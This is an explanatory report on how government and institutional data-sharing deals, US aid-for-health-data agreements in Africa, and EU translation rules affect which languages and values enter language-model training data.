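# Bilateral data-sharing deals and whose languages and values enter AI training data

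## What a data-sharing deal is and how text becomes model behaviour

A data-sharing deal is an agreement in which one party gives another access to data it holds. Governments, national libraries and publishers now sign such deals with the companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to write from very large collections of text. Most of these deals have two parties, at least one of which is usually a public body.

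If a country gives its newspapers to a foreign AI developer, the developer's model might become better at the country's language. It might also answer questions about religion, immigration or raising children more as the country's people would. Officials tend not to separate these two effects. At the beginning of 2025 Estonia's Ministry of Justice offered Meta, the owner of Facebook, a national collection of almost 4 billion words. Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, reported in *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words* that the ministry expected models to become more proficient in Estonian and also to understand "the cultural context of Estonia". (That evening the ministry retitled its press release, and it told a newspaper that it had made no separate deal with Meta.) The Welsh Government described a narrower aim in September 2026. Stubbs (2026) reported in *Welsh Government partners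 with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI* that the government had promised data and expertise to the AI company Cosine so that Cosine's model would understand and process Welsh better.

### Treaties, memoranda, licences and crawling

The Government of Flanders' *Explanatory notes on international treaties and Memoranda of Understanding* distinguish treaties, which create obligations under international law, from memoranda of understanding, which bind their signatories only politically or morally. The notes also state that a memorandum doesn't need parliament's assent and that bodies without the power to make treaties can sign one.

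Australia and Singapore have both a binding treaty and a non-binding memorandum. The treaty, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) as the *Australia-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement*, is binding, but its article on data-sharing projects says only that the two governments "shall endeavour" to collaborate on them. The accompanying memorandum, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry as the *MOU on Data Innovation*, covers similar topics and states that it creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Neither mentions newspapers or language models, and the data in such agreements need not be text. The recent US health agreements, for example, concern medical data. A June 2026 memorandum between Kathmandu University and India's Bhashini division, a government language-technology unit, is more relevant because it concerns building datasets of Nepali. The Nepali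 daily Kantipur (2026) reported the signing in *Nepal-India sign cooperation agreement on linguistic AI and digital systems*.

A licence is a contract in which a rightsholder lets a developer use text on stated terms. The Norwegian newspaper agreement, described in a later section, is one way to negotiate such permission. OpenAI has invited data holders to contribute either to a public archive, which anyone may train on, or to private datasets for its own models. It cited as an example its work with Iceland's government and the company Miðeind, whose curated Icelandic datasets it used to improve GPT-4.

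A web crawler follows links and copies public pages without any negotiation, and whoever runs it decides afterwards what to keep. Crawled text makes up the bulk of most training corpora (the collections from which models learn), so it is the baseline for judging any deal.

### From text to a trained model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. A developer can then continue pretraining the finished model on more raw text, often in a single language. In post-training, the last stage, the model learns how to respond to people, using instructions, sample answers and ratings. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) used both continued pretraining and post-training to improve an existing multilingual model's Estonian.

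Donated newspapers normally enter at one of the two raw-text stages, before post-training. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) describes an experiment by Weeber and colleagues in which post-training a model only on English political preferences shifted its answers almost uniformly in five European languages. A later stage run elsewhere, in another language, can therefore change what a model learned about politics from a country's newspapers.

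How much a source counts in the raw-text stages depends on its corpus share, the fraction of the tokens seen in training that comes from it. If source i holds n_i tokens and the developer gives it a sampling weight w_i, then

share of source i = w_i n_i / Σ w_j n_j

where the sum runs over all sources. With every weight at 1, shares simply follow size. A weight of 10 means that the model sees a source ten times as often, relative to its size, as a source with a weight of 1. Take a donation of 4 billion words, assume two tokens to the word, and add it to 10 trillion tokens of other text. Its share is 8 / 10,008, or 0.08%. Raise its weight to 10 and the share becomes 0.8%. The donor controls one number in that formula, the size of the gift. The developer controls the rest.

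Developers of multilingual models rarely pick a weight for each language by hand. Most use a rule that makes a language's share of the training text proportional to n_i^α, where n_i is the amount of text available in that language and α is below 1. This narrows the gap between languages with a lot of text and those with little. *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance* (2022) traces the rule to multilingual BERT, an early model, and gives the usual range of α as 0.2 to 0.7. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) writes α as 1/τ, where τ is called the "temperature". Without such a correction, English dominates the training text. In *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of models for South-East Asia, sampling by word count would have made the text 94.3% English.

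Suppose a large language has 1,000 billion tokens of text and a small one has 10 billion. Sampling by size alone would give the small language 1% of training. With α = 0.5, each language's share is proportional to the square root of its size, so the ratio is ten to one and the small language gets 9.1%. If a deal doubles its text to 20 billion tokens, its share rises to 12.4%, a gain of about a third. The deal also reduces repetition. In a training run of 1,000 billion tokens, the model would go over the small language's text about six times instead of nine, so more of its training on that language would be on new text.

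The same gift can have a different effect under another rule. *UniMax* (2023) proposes dividing the training budget as evenly as possible among languages while capping how many times any text repeats. Under a cap of four passes, the gift in the example would double the small language's presence in training, from 40 billion tokens to 80 billion, compared with an increase of a third under the previous rule.

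### A language, a place and a people's values

Text in a language teaches a model that language. It may also carry knowledge about a place and the values of the people who live there, but a text can easily provide one of the three without the others. Arvi Tavast, the director of the Institute of the Estonian Language, said in a radio interview reported in ERR's *EKI* that about 60% of the Estonian corpus comes from the media, and that the rest includes EU legislation, forum comments, academic papers and fiction. An EU regulation in Estonian teaches a model grammar and legal vocabulary but hardly anything about what Estonians in particular think, since Germans and Greeks have the same regulation in their own languages. A history of Estonia written in English would teach it about the place but not the language. Newspapers carry the language, local facts and opinions, though only the opinions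 of people they publish or quote.

Several populations can also share one language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared models with survey results, using Arabic data from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco and Spanish data from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Adding more Arabic text to a corpus does not determine which of those Arabic-speaking populations a model comes to resemble.

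### How researchers measure values

In these deals, value alignment means how closely the values a model expresses match those of a stated group of people. The usual source for what those people think is the World Values Survey. In its latest wave, 93,728 respondents in 64 countries answered standard questions between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers put the same questions to a model and calculate how far its answers are from each country's. A popular version uses ten questions, on topics such as trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, and converts the answers into a position on a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression.

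A model's position on the map is less solid than it looks. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions to twelve models in 30 wordings, and repeated one wording with ten random seeds. They added the spread due to wording to the spread due to chance, and divided the sum by the spread between models. The result exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and question, so in those pairs the noise was larger than the differences the test is meant to detect. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries. GPT-4o failed on six of its ten questions, so the problem was not limited to small models.

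Some models also refuse to answer such questions or choose the middle of the scale. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, therefore turn the questions into dilemmas. For example, they ask whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, instead of asking how important religion is. The dilemmas are only a partial fix, because when 65 people in Vietnam answered both versions, their answers to the dilemmas tracked their survey answers for six of the ten values.

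A second questionnaire comes from Geert Hofstede, whose first survey covered 116,000 people in 40 countries who worked with IBM. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) explains that the questionnaire has 24 questions and yields six dimensions, each computed from four of the questions. Critics have long objected that it equates cultures with countries. It is also hard to apply to a single model, because the formulas compare groups of people. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) treated 50 surveys of the same model as a population of 50. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) turned the model's randomness setting up to 2 to imitate human variety, and changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" to make sure the model responded. The variety in those answers comes from the setting, and the reworded questions make the model describe its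 picture of other people.

The third method, which needs no survey, is to ask a model the same thing in two languages and compare the answers. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models across 16 languages and 14 political topics. For each combination, the model wrote passages for a position, passages against it and neutral ones, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Most of the total variation in that neutral point, 88%, came from how the request was worded. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. The pattern across languages matched known cultural values no better than chance.

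The main weakness of paired answers for this question is that they can show that a model answers differently in Spanish and in English without showing that the Spanish answer is closer to what Spanish speakers think. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also found that the size of some shifts between languages, and in a few cases their direction, depended on the wording and the questionnaire. Models also differ in how often their answers change with the language. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 97.9% of the votes put to it, while a Mistral model did so on only 50.0%.

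### The four links

The partner population of a deal is the people whose data it covers, not the government or institution that signs for them. A deal can tilt a model toward that population only if four links hold: access, inclusion, effect and representation. If any link fails, the deal may still do some good in other ways.

A deal provides access when it supplies text the training corpus would otherwise lack. OpenAI's invitation to partners asked for data "not already easily accessible online". It is doubtful that the Estonian deal supplied such text. Tavast thought that the major developers had probably processed far more Estonian than his institute's corpus held, and he stressed that Meta got the same conditions as everyone else. The institute's collection has since grown to 8.03 billion words, and Uiboaed and Aedmaa, in *Advancing Language Resources*, list Meta and Mistral AI among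 the institute's partners. A deal can also matter because it gives permission to use text. Nisu and Vare (2026), in *The Digital Rescue Operation of the Estonian Language*, write that legal uncertainty, especially over copyright, often hinders the use of language data. The evidence on access comes from the texts of agreements and counts of what corpora already contain.

Inclusion means that the developer gives the text noticeable weight in training. The evidence for this is whatever developers publish about their data mixtures, and their incentives do not always favour small languages. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a small multilingual model, reports a test of the flattening rule at α = 0.3. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 3.86 to 3.22 in the model's low-resource language (one with little digital text) but rose from 7.37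 to 8.42 in one of its large languages. The developers decided against giving small languages extra weight because they cared more about the large ones.

A text has an effect if including it in the training data changes the model's answers. The clearest evidence comes from experiments comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the text. Tests of deployed models are weaker evidence, because a difference between a model's Estonian and English answers may come from the newspapers it was trained on, from post-training, or from a poor translation of the question.

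Representation means that the model's behaviour moves toward the population, and not only toward its government or publishers. Judging this requires survey data and knowledge of the text's provenance (who wrote it and under whose control). State media are the obvious worry. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembles 118 million articles from government-owned or government-influenced outlets, finds that such outlets supply up to 17.8% of all web text in Uyghur. Comparing a model's answers in two languages can mislead. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), a test of models that read both images and text, 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts had state-aligned framing, against 5.85% for English prompts. A researcher who looked only for a difference between the languages might mistake that for a move toward Chinese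 speakers. Checking would require asking Chinese speakers, and a national average of their answers would not be enough, because a newspaper archive could easily pull a model toward the people who write and read newspapers without bringing it closer to anyone else in the country.

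## What governments have signed: the texts of the agreements

An agreement between two governments normally names the data that one will give the other, so its text is the first place to look for evidence of access. The most disputed recent examples are health agreements. Since December 2025 the United States has signed them with dozens of countries, and it has asked many of those countries for access to health data in return for aid. *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a tracker from the American advocacy group Public Citizen, lists 36 countries, 25 of them in Africa.

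Critics fear that American companies will train AI on this data, but they have cited no case in which this has happened. No clause that journalists or lawyers have quoted from the agreements provides for AI training.

### Aid in return for health data

The agreements carry out the America First Global Health Strategy, which the Trump administration introduced after dismantling the US Agency for International Development. *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) describes a common template. The US at first keeps paying for medicines and health workers, and the partner government gradually takes over the cost. The partner also builds data systems that track diseases and services, and the US releases further money according to the results. A government that withheld the data would struggle to show it had earned the next payment.

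A deal can involve up to three documents. The main one, usually a memorandum of understanding, sets out programmes and budgets. A data-sharing agreement governs access to the country's health information systems. A specimen-sharing agreement covers samples of viruses and other pathogens, together with the data that describe them. The last two set different rules on who may use what, so a claim about "the health deals" may be true of only one of them.

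Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. The *Cooperation Framework* (Governments of the United States and Kenya, 2025) mostly sets out plans. The US "intends" to pay for laboratory supplies, and Kenya "intends" to take health workers onto its payroll. The data-sharing agreement uses firmer language. In the passages People Daily quotes, Kenya "shall provide" relevant data from "Covered Data Systems" for seven years. The two governments decide together which systems those are, what data they yield and who may use them.

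Kenya sends data to the United States, mostly as totals. The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal* quotes a clause that limits what Kenya shares to "aggregate-level data" from dashboards and reporting tools, such as the number of malaria cases in a county. The United States gives Kenya money, including $175 million for its data systems. Kenya also has to keep the systems running and, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *List of Conditions U.S. Must Meet in New Health Deal with Kenya*, warn the US of outages that could affect American access.

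Lawyers disagree about what the US may do with the data afterwards. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2025), in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, find that the agreement expressly prohibits the US from using the data for anything other than the purposes of the health programme. Kenya keeps ownership, and Kenyan law prevails if the two countries' laws conflict. Munga and Mosero find no binding restriction on secondary use (use beyond the original purpose) and no clear limit on passing the data to others.

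The quoted wording supports Maleche and colleagues' reading, at least for health statistics. In People Daily's extract, Kenya provides the data "for purposes of implementation of the Cooperation Framework". Munga and Mosero, who are particularly worried about pathogen data, concede that the agreement neither prohibits nor authorises using it for other purposes. The two readings nearly agree on enforcement. Maleche and colleagues found no effective way for Kenya to check what the US does with the data, and they consider the permitted purposes, which include surveillance and analytics, so broad that checking may not be feasible.

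The legal scholar Shirley Genga reviewed the data-sharing agreement article by article in JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) and found no provision on AI. Her main worry was privacy, since AI can sometimes identify people in anonymous records. Munga and Mosero go further and list the training of biomedical AI models among the possible uses of the data. African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that Washington is increasingly tying aid to data that American technology companies can use for training, but it cites no document for this.

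### Uganda's terms and the State Department's reply

Uganda's data-sharing agreement became public only through the press. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained it and reported that it gives the US direct, real-time access to nine national health data systems for seven years. The systems include the central repository of health information, laboratory data and the electronic medical records system. Uganda must give American officials and their contractors logins "or other secure access mechanisms".

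PEPFAR, the main US programme against HIV, used to build its own systems for anonymised data and keep them separate from partner governments' health records. Under the new approach, the US accesses those governments' systems instead. Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, told ProPublica that the US would never accept such terms itself.

The Ugandan agreement calls for aggregated data without personal identifiers, to be used in delivering and auditing health care. It allows sensitive personal data to be shared only if the people concerned consent, an international health emergency requires it, and no other method would be timely and accurate enough. Privacy experts who examined the deals for ProPublica still thought the terms were vague and lacked the usual language limiting what data the recipient collects and how it uses that data.

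The State Department rejects the criticism. Its spokesperson Tommy Pigott told ProPublica that the agreements share only the kinds of aggregated, de-identified data that disease programmes have used for years, that all sharing follows each country's laws, and that the US government receives no personally identifiable information. Pigott's response addresses the complaint about privacy more directly than the one about AI. Companies can also train models on anonymous totals, so even if he is right, the data might still be reused for that purpose.

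For language models, however, the content of the data matters more than any of these clauses. A table of tuberculosis cases by district contains no Luganda, one of Uganda's main languages, and no opinions about religion or family. Clinicians' notes would contain some language, and Uganda's medical records system may hold many of them, but the agreement calls for aggregate data. Training a chatbot on everything the agreement normally permits the US to receive would probably not make its values any more Ugandan. The health deals are useful as evidence of how governments bargain over data and how much of the bargain the public gets to see.

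### Where companies may use the data

The specimen-sharing agreements are more explicit about companies. In the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), a template with a blank for the partner's name, the partner consents to the US passing specimens and related data to up to ten American entities outside the government. The purpose must be to develop diagnostics or "medical countermeasures", a term that covers vaccines and drugs, and each recipient must be able to help with that development.

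At least nine African countries have signed agreements of this kind. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026) reports that these countries must send data and specimens within five days of a US request, and that the agreements do not specify which companies or institutions will receive them. Public Citizen (2026) compared seven signed agreements with the template and found no improvement in the wording that lets the US choose its industry partners. It also found that the agreements differ in how many outside entities may receive the data, and in whether the partner government has a right to know when they receive it.

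So these texts explicitly allow commercial use within a stated purpose. A company could perhaps argue that training a model to recognise a disease counts as developing a diagnostic, though the template's clause doesn't mention training. Such a model would learn from biological data, not from what people write. The template also lets a country supply genetic sequences through a public database, instead of or as well as sending them to the US. If that database were open, any AI developer could get the sequences, and the limit of ten recipients would do little to restrict access to them.

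Kenya did not agree to share specimens. Ouma Oluga, a senior health official quoted in *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* (Jerving, 2025), said the Americans had really wanted a specimen-sharing agreement. The template called for 25 years of sharing. Kenya instead offered to share data on request if its regulators approve and the data relates to work the US supports.

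### Zimbabwe, Ghana and Zambia

Three governments turned down the terms they were first offered. Zimbabwe left talks on a $367 million agreement in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Africa health chief says 'huge concerns' over data security in US deals* (2026). African Business reports that Nick Mangwana, the permanent secretary of the information ministry, said Zimbabwe left because it would have handed over data and biological samples with no guarantee of access to the resulting medicines, and because the US was not offering its own epidemiological data in exchange. In September the US announced it had ended all health assistance to Zimbabwe.

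Ghana rejected the proposed data-sharing agreement and asked for better terms. Its objections concerned control. According to Newsday, Ghana's data protection chief said the agreement covered metadata, data models and reporting tools as well as health datasets. Up to ten American entities could have used them without Ghana's prior approval, and Ghana would only have been informed. The proposal therefore allowed the same kind of onward sharing for health data that the specimen template allows for samples. DW valued the deal at about $109 million and reported a further objection, that Ghana would have had to bypass the parliamentary ratification its constitution requires.

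These descriptions of the drafts come from officials who opposed them, and a signed agreement may be quite different. After the outcry in Kenya, some governments obtained shorter sharing periods and extra protections. Senegal's deal is one sign of the change. In the announcement quoted by Munga and Mosero, the US denies that the memorandum gives it access to private patient data and confirms that Senegalese law governs data protection.

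Zambia signed a health agreement with the US on 8 October 2026, after holding out for ten months. The US had agreed to drop the clauses on specimens and patient data. In May, Zambia's foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, had called the proposed data terms a violation of privacy. Part of the delay was over minerals, as the US had also been seeking better access to Zambia's deposits, Cullinan (2026) reports in *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement*. The US will contribute $1.52 billion over five years, according to Zimba (2026) in *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*.

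Al Mouahidi (2026), in *Zambia secures $1.5bn US health funding after revising data-sharing terms*, reports that Zambia will still share the data the two sides need to monitor and evaluate the programmes. The only Zambian text in Public Citizen's tracker is an unsigned draft, so the public must rely mainly on the Zambian government's account of what the final version omits. But Zambia got the funding without the clauses that the US had spent months defending. Its copper may have helped, and a country with less to offer might not have got the same terms.

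### Kenya's agreement in court

Senator Okiya Omtatah and the Consumer Federation of Kenya challenged the Kenyan agreement within a week of signing, arguing among other things that the government had signed it without consulting the public. The High Court suspended the data-sharing provisions on 11 December 2025 and the whole agreement on 19 December.

The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension on 12 May 2026 while the government pursued its appeal, and gave its reasons in October. allAfrica's *Kenya: Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal* (2026) reports that the judges feared a longer suspension would interrupt treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and that some patients could die. They did not decide whether the agreement was constitutional.

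The High Court answered that question on 8 December 2026, when Justice Patricia Nyaundi ruled that the process behind the agreement had failed to meet the constitution's requirements for public participation, and that the data-sharing agreement also violated the constitution. She refused the government's request for a 30-day grace period to consult diplomats and legislators, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). Both agreements became void immediately. The data-sharing agreement had been free to operate since May.

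KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya – USA Health Cooperation Framework* (2026), a notice from the Kenyan health-rights organisation where Maleche and Wafula work, reports that the court considered the deal a binding bilateral agreement but not a treaty. The court held that the executive still could not commit the people of Kenya to it without meaningful public participation. A government that wanted to give a foreign company the nation's newspapers or broadcasts might face a similar challenge, at least where the constitution requires such participation. The ruling also distinguishes a country's people from the officials who sign for them, which the published memoranda usually do not.

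A court can stop future transfers more easily than it can undo past ones. According to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026), the consumer federation had argued that Kenyan courts and regulators would be unable to recall the data or restrict its use abroad once the US had it. The problem is even harder with text that a developer has already used for training. Deleting the files would not change the trained model, and removing the influence of a particular newspaper archive could require retraining it.

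### Agreements about AI

The AI agreements that governments signed in 2026 mostly provide for cooperation between experts rather than the supply of training data. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) covers the two countries' AI safety institutes, public bodies that study the risks of AI. The institutes may exchange information on technologies, risks and testing methods, carry out joint research, and send each other staff. The listed activities do not include exchanging training datasets.

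The memorandum's other clauses would make it a poor basis for a data-sharing deal. The two departments do not intend it to cover information about identifiable people, and it doesn't authorise the sharing of classified material. It leaves intellectual property questions to separate licences or contracts. It doesn't commit either side to spending money, and it creates no legally binding rights or obligations. The institutes could still send each other test questions under the heading of "evaluations", and could make a separate arrangement for data. Test questions might show that a model serves French-speaking Canadians badly, but they wouldn't provide the text needed to correct it.

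The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) announces cooperation on secure computing infrastructure, research and its commercial use, and training skilled workers. It does not mention sharing datasets. Access to this infrastructure might eventually help someone build a better model for German or Canadian French, but that would depend on what text the builders already had.

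In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that ten of the founders are African and twelve Asian, and that Russia and Brazil are also members. China, which proposed the organisation, says its aims are international cooperation and global governance of AI. The announcement does not commit members to pooling text in their languages, but they could later use the organisation to do so, and their combined text could be quite different from today's English-heavy corpora.

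Trade agreements come only slightly closer, since even the Australia–Singapore treaty's article on data-sharing projects, described earlier, only commits the two countries to try. The memoranda that concern language are smaller and more specific. Kathmandu University's memorandum with India's Bhashini division covers Nepali datasets, and one between Latvia and Ukraine, described in a later section, covers language models. Language is the reason for these agreements, and the institutions involved have some idea of how they would use a corpus.

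### What the public can read

Many of the texts are secret. Public Citizen's tracker has the main health agreement for 20 of its 36 countries, drafts for two more, and nothing for the other 14. The State Department has posted some of the specimen-sharing agreements but none of the data-sharing ones. The tracker links to only one signed data-sharing agreement, Kenya's.

The US government has also taken down texts it had already published. American law requires it to disclose international agreements promptly after concluding them. Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* records that on 13 March 2026 the State Department posted five of the health agreements, those with Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda. It removed them days later, after *The New York Times* had reported that the US was linking aid for Zambia to minerals. Human Rights Watch (2026) obtained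 the agreements with Rwanda and Liberia only through leaks. The State Department told ProPublica that it was protecting sensitive negotiations and would release the texts once it had finished negotiating with every partner. It expects to answer ProPublica's own request for records in September 2027, when the Kenyan agreement will be almost two years old.

The published texts differ too much to support guesses about the unpublished ones. The US may audit the programmes it pays for, and the agreements use very different terms for the data it can demand for those audits. JURIST's *HRW: US to exchange health aid for access to surveillance data in seven African countries* reports that Mozambique, Rwanda and Liberia promise "any data", while Nigeria promises "regulated data access" and Kenya makes its cooperation conditional on its own regulations. Liberia has no national data privacy law to limit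 what "any data" covers, and its data-sharing agreement remains unpublished.

A statement that two governments "intend" to cooperate is poor evidence that any data has moved, and a memorandum can expire without either side having sent a file. Firm wording doesn't prove that data has moved either. Kenya's data-sharing agreement stated that Kenya "shall provide" data for seven years, but a court voided it after one year.

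Even a complete and binding text would show only what the recipient may do with the data. To find out whether a company had trained a model on it, someone would need the company's record of its training sources, or an auditor with access to that record. Maleche and colleagues recommend independent audits and public reports on how the US uses Kenyan data. In the agreements made public so far, nobody has pointed to a clause requiring a developer to report what it trained on.

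## Languages whose text exists because a treaty requires it

For most of the agreements in the previous section, it is unclear whether any text has reached a developer. The European Union's language rules have a longer and more public record. They require EU institutions to translate laws into 24 languages, some of which have little other digital text, and developers train language models on the translations. The basic regulation dates from 1958 and was not written with AI in mind.

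### How official status produces training text

The EU's treaties give citizens the right to write to its official bodies in any official language and receive a reply in that language. Council Regulation No 1 of 1958 requires the institutions to draft regulations and other documents of general application in the official languages. *Empowering Europe with Language Data for European AI* (Ellinides, 2026) gives figures for the text this has produced. The European Commission's translation department, DG Translation, translates about 2.5 million pages a year. EU institutions store their translations in a shared database, Euramis, which now holds 2 billion sentences, or about 100 billion tokens.

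A country that joins the EU must accept all existing EU law, so translators have to translate the older legislation too. In *The JRC-Acquis*, Steinberger, Pouliquen and colleagues describe a corpus built from this law, with almost 8,000 documents in a typical language.

Publishing the text takes a separate decision. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had used these translations for years before the EU's publications office agreed to let it release the JRC-Acquis, and then only for research. The Commission's translation memory, DGT-TM, which pairs sentences with their translations, has looser terms. A 2011 Commission decision lets anyone reuse it free of charge, even commercially, if they name the source (Steinberger, Eisele and colleagues, 2013, *DGT-TM*). Euramis itself is closed to outsiders, according to the European Commission.

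A company in California can train on the Maltese text in DGT-TM without a bilateral deal, on the same terms as a company in Valletta. Official status can therefore help a language in any model whose developer uses the text.

### The corpora and their sizes

Europarl, the oldest of the three main EU collections, contains debates of the European Parliament. The *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996-2011* (2012) covers 21 languages, but not Maltese, Irish or Croatian. Most of the languages added in the 2004 enlargement have far less text than the older ones because their part of the corpus starts in 2007. *Statistics on the DGT-Translation Memory (DGT-TM)* (Schlüter, 2024) gives counts for every DGT-TM release since 2007.

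| Language | Europarl (million words) | JRC-Acquis (million words) | DGT-TM, releases 2007–2024 (million words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.0 | 9.9 | 197.3 |
| French | 54.2 | 10.2 | 176.2 |
| German | 47.2 | 8.7 | 130.9 |
| Latvian | 12.1 | 8.1 | 120.5 |
| Maltese | none | 10.0 | 118.8 |
| Estonian | 11.4 | 7.2 | 107.5 |
| Croatian | none | none | 73.2 |
| Irish | none | none | 35.0 |

DGT-TM has less than twice as much English as Maltese, while on the web the ratio is in the thousands. Oepen, Bañón and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets*, counted the text in three large multilingual web collections for OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models. Measured in characters, the Maltese text in DGT-TM is about half the size of the largest Maltese web collection they found. For Irish the figure is 10%, for Estonian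 2%, and for German about 0.05%. The web collections probably include some EU documents already, so the two amounts can't be added together. The same legal obligation therefore makes a large difference to Maltese and almost none to German.

The United Nations has six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. *The United Nations Parallel Corpus v1.0* (Ziemski, Junczys-Dowmunt and Pouliquen, 2016) describes a collection of UN documents that human translators produced between 1990 and 2014. The collection contains nearly 800,000 documents, according to Slator, a news site for the translation industry. The text aligned between Arabic and English contains 587 million tokens, according to Sketch Engine's *UNPC*.

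That is a lot of text by EU standards, but it adds little to what already exists in the UN's languages. The largest Spanish web collection in the OpenEuroLLM catalogue has 471 billion tokens, so another 600 million would add about 0.1%. The UN text mattered more in the 2000s, when researchers with American defence funding trained systems on it to translate Arabic and Chinese into English. The UN text is also poor evidence about the effect of official status, because all six languages were already widely used when they became official.

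### When the obligation starts or stops

Irish provides better evidence because its legal position changed within a few years, too quickly for changes in the number of speakers or in Ireland's wealth to explain much. When Ireland joined in 1973, the EU translated only its treaties into Irish. Irish became an official language in 2007, but an exemption let the institutions leave many documents untranslated. The European Commission (2022) reports that Ireland asked in 2015 for a gradual end to the exemption, which expired on 1 January 2022.

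Schlüter's counts follow these changes closely. DGT-TM measures text in translation units, which are mostly sentences. In the 2016 release, Irish had 2% as many units as Estonian, a language with no exemption. That figure rose to 22% in the 2021 release, 83% in 2022 and 97% in 2024. About three-quarters of the Irish words in DGT-TM come from the last three releases.

The biggest jump seems to have come just before the exemption ended. The translation blog Words to Deeds (2012) noted that the 2012 release contained texts from 2011. If later releases have the same lag, the 2022 release contains texts from 2021. This fits the Government of Ireland's *Ending of Irish derogation*, which says that the exemption shrank as the institutions' capacity to translate grew. The Irish Times' *Irish gains full official and working status in the EU* (2022) reported that the institutions had about 170 Irish-language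 staff by the start of 2022 and expected to have about 200 soon.

Maltese and Croatian show the same pattern. Malta joined the EU in 2004, but translation into Maltese was not compulsory for the first three years. The DGT-TM release covering 2004 to 2010 has only a quarter as many Maltese units as Estonian ones. Croatian was absent until Croatia joined in 2013, and by the 2015 release it had nearly as many units as Estonian.

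So a language rule can reliably produce text, which the memoranda in the previous section can't guarantee. But the annual amount is modest. The 2024 release contains about 11 million words of Irish, roughly 3% of the size of the largest Irish web collection.

### Languages with and without the status

The table compares languages that have EU status with similar ones that don't. It gives the largest web collection that Oepen and colleagues found for each language, and shows whether *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) supports the language. EuroLLM-22B is an open model that researchers in Lisbon and elsewhere trained from scratch for European users.

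| Language | Official EU language | Web text (billion tokens) | Supported by EuroLLM-22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | since 2004 | 0.6 | yes |
| Irish | since 2007, fully since 2022 | 0.8 | yes |
| Basque | no | 2.0 | no |
| Icelandic | no | 3.9 | no |
| Catalan | no | 18.1 | yes |
| Welsh | no | not in the catalogue | no |

Maltese and Irish have the least web text of the five languages with a count. English is also an official language in Malta and Ireland, and the low counts are more likely to result from how much people there write online in English than from any harm done by official status.

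Estonian and Icelandic make a fairer pair, since each is the main language of a small, prosperous country. Estonian has 14.3 billion tokens of web text for about 1.4 million people, and Icelandic has 3.9 billion for about 400,000. Each has roughly 10,000 tokens per inhabitant, although only Estonian is an official EU language. Maltese has about 1,100. Iceland isn't a perfect control, because it applies much EU law through the European Economic Area. The Joint Research Centre's *ECDC Translation Memory* (2015), a small corpus on public health, also includes Icelandic. Still, the amount of web text in a language seems to depend far more on whether people use it for everyday writing than on whether the EU translates into it.

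Catalan has no EU status, yet it has more than twenty times as much web text as Irish. This doesn't show that EU status doesn't help, because Catalan also has perhaps ten million speakers and a wealthy region whose government pays for language technology. Catalan, Basque and Galician have been co-official in Spain since 1978. European Movement Ireland reports that Spain asked the EU in 2023 to make them official languages and that the proposal failed to win support from other member states in 2025.

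If the proposal had succeeded decades ago and Catalan now had as much text in DGT-TM as Spanish does, that text would equal about 1.6% of the Catalan already on the web. For Basque, the figure would be about 16%. Catalan speakers have good political reasons to want official status, but getting more training text is not a strong reason.

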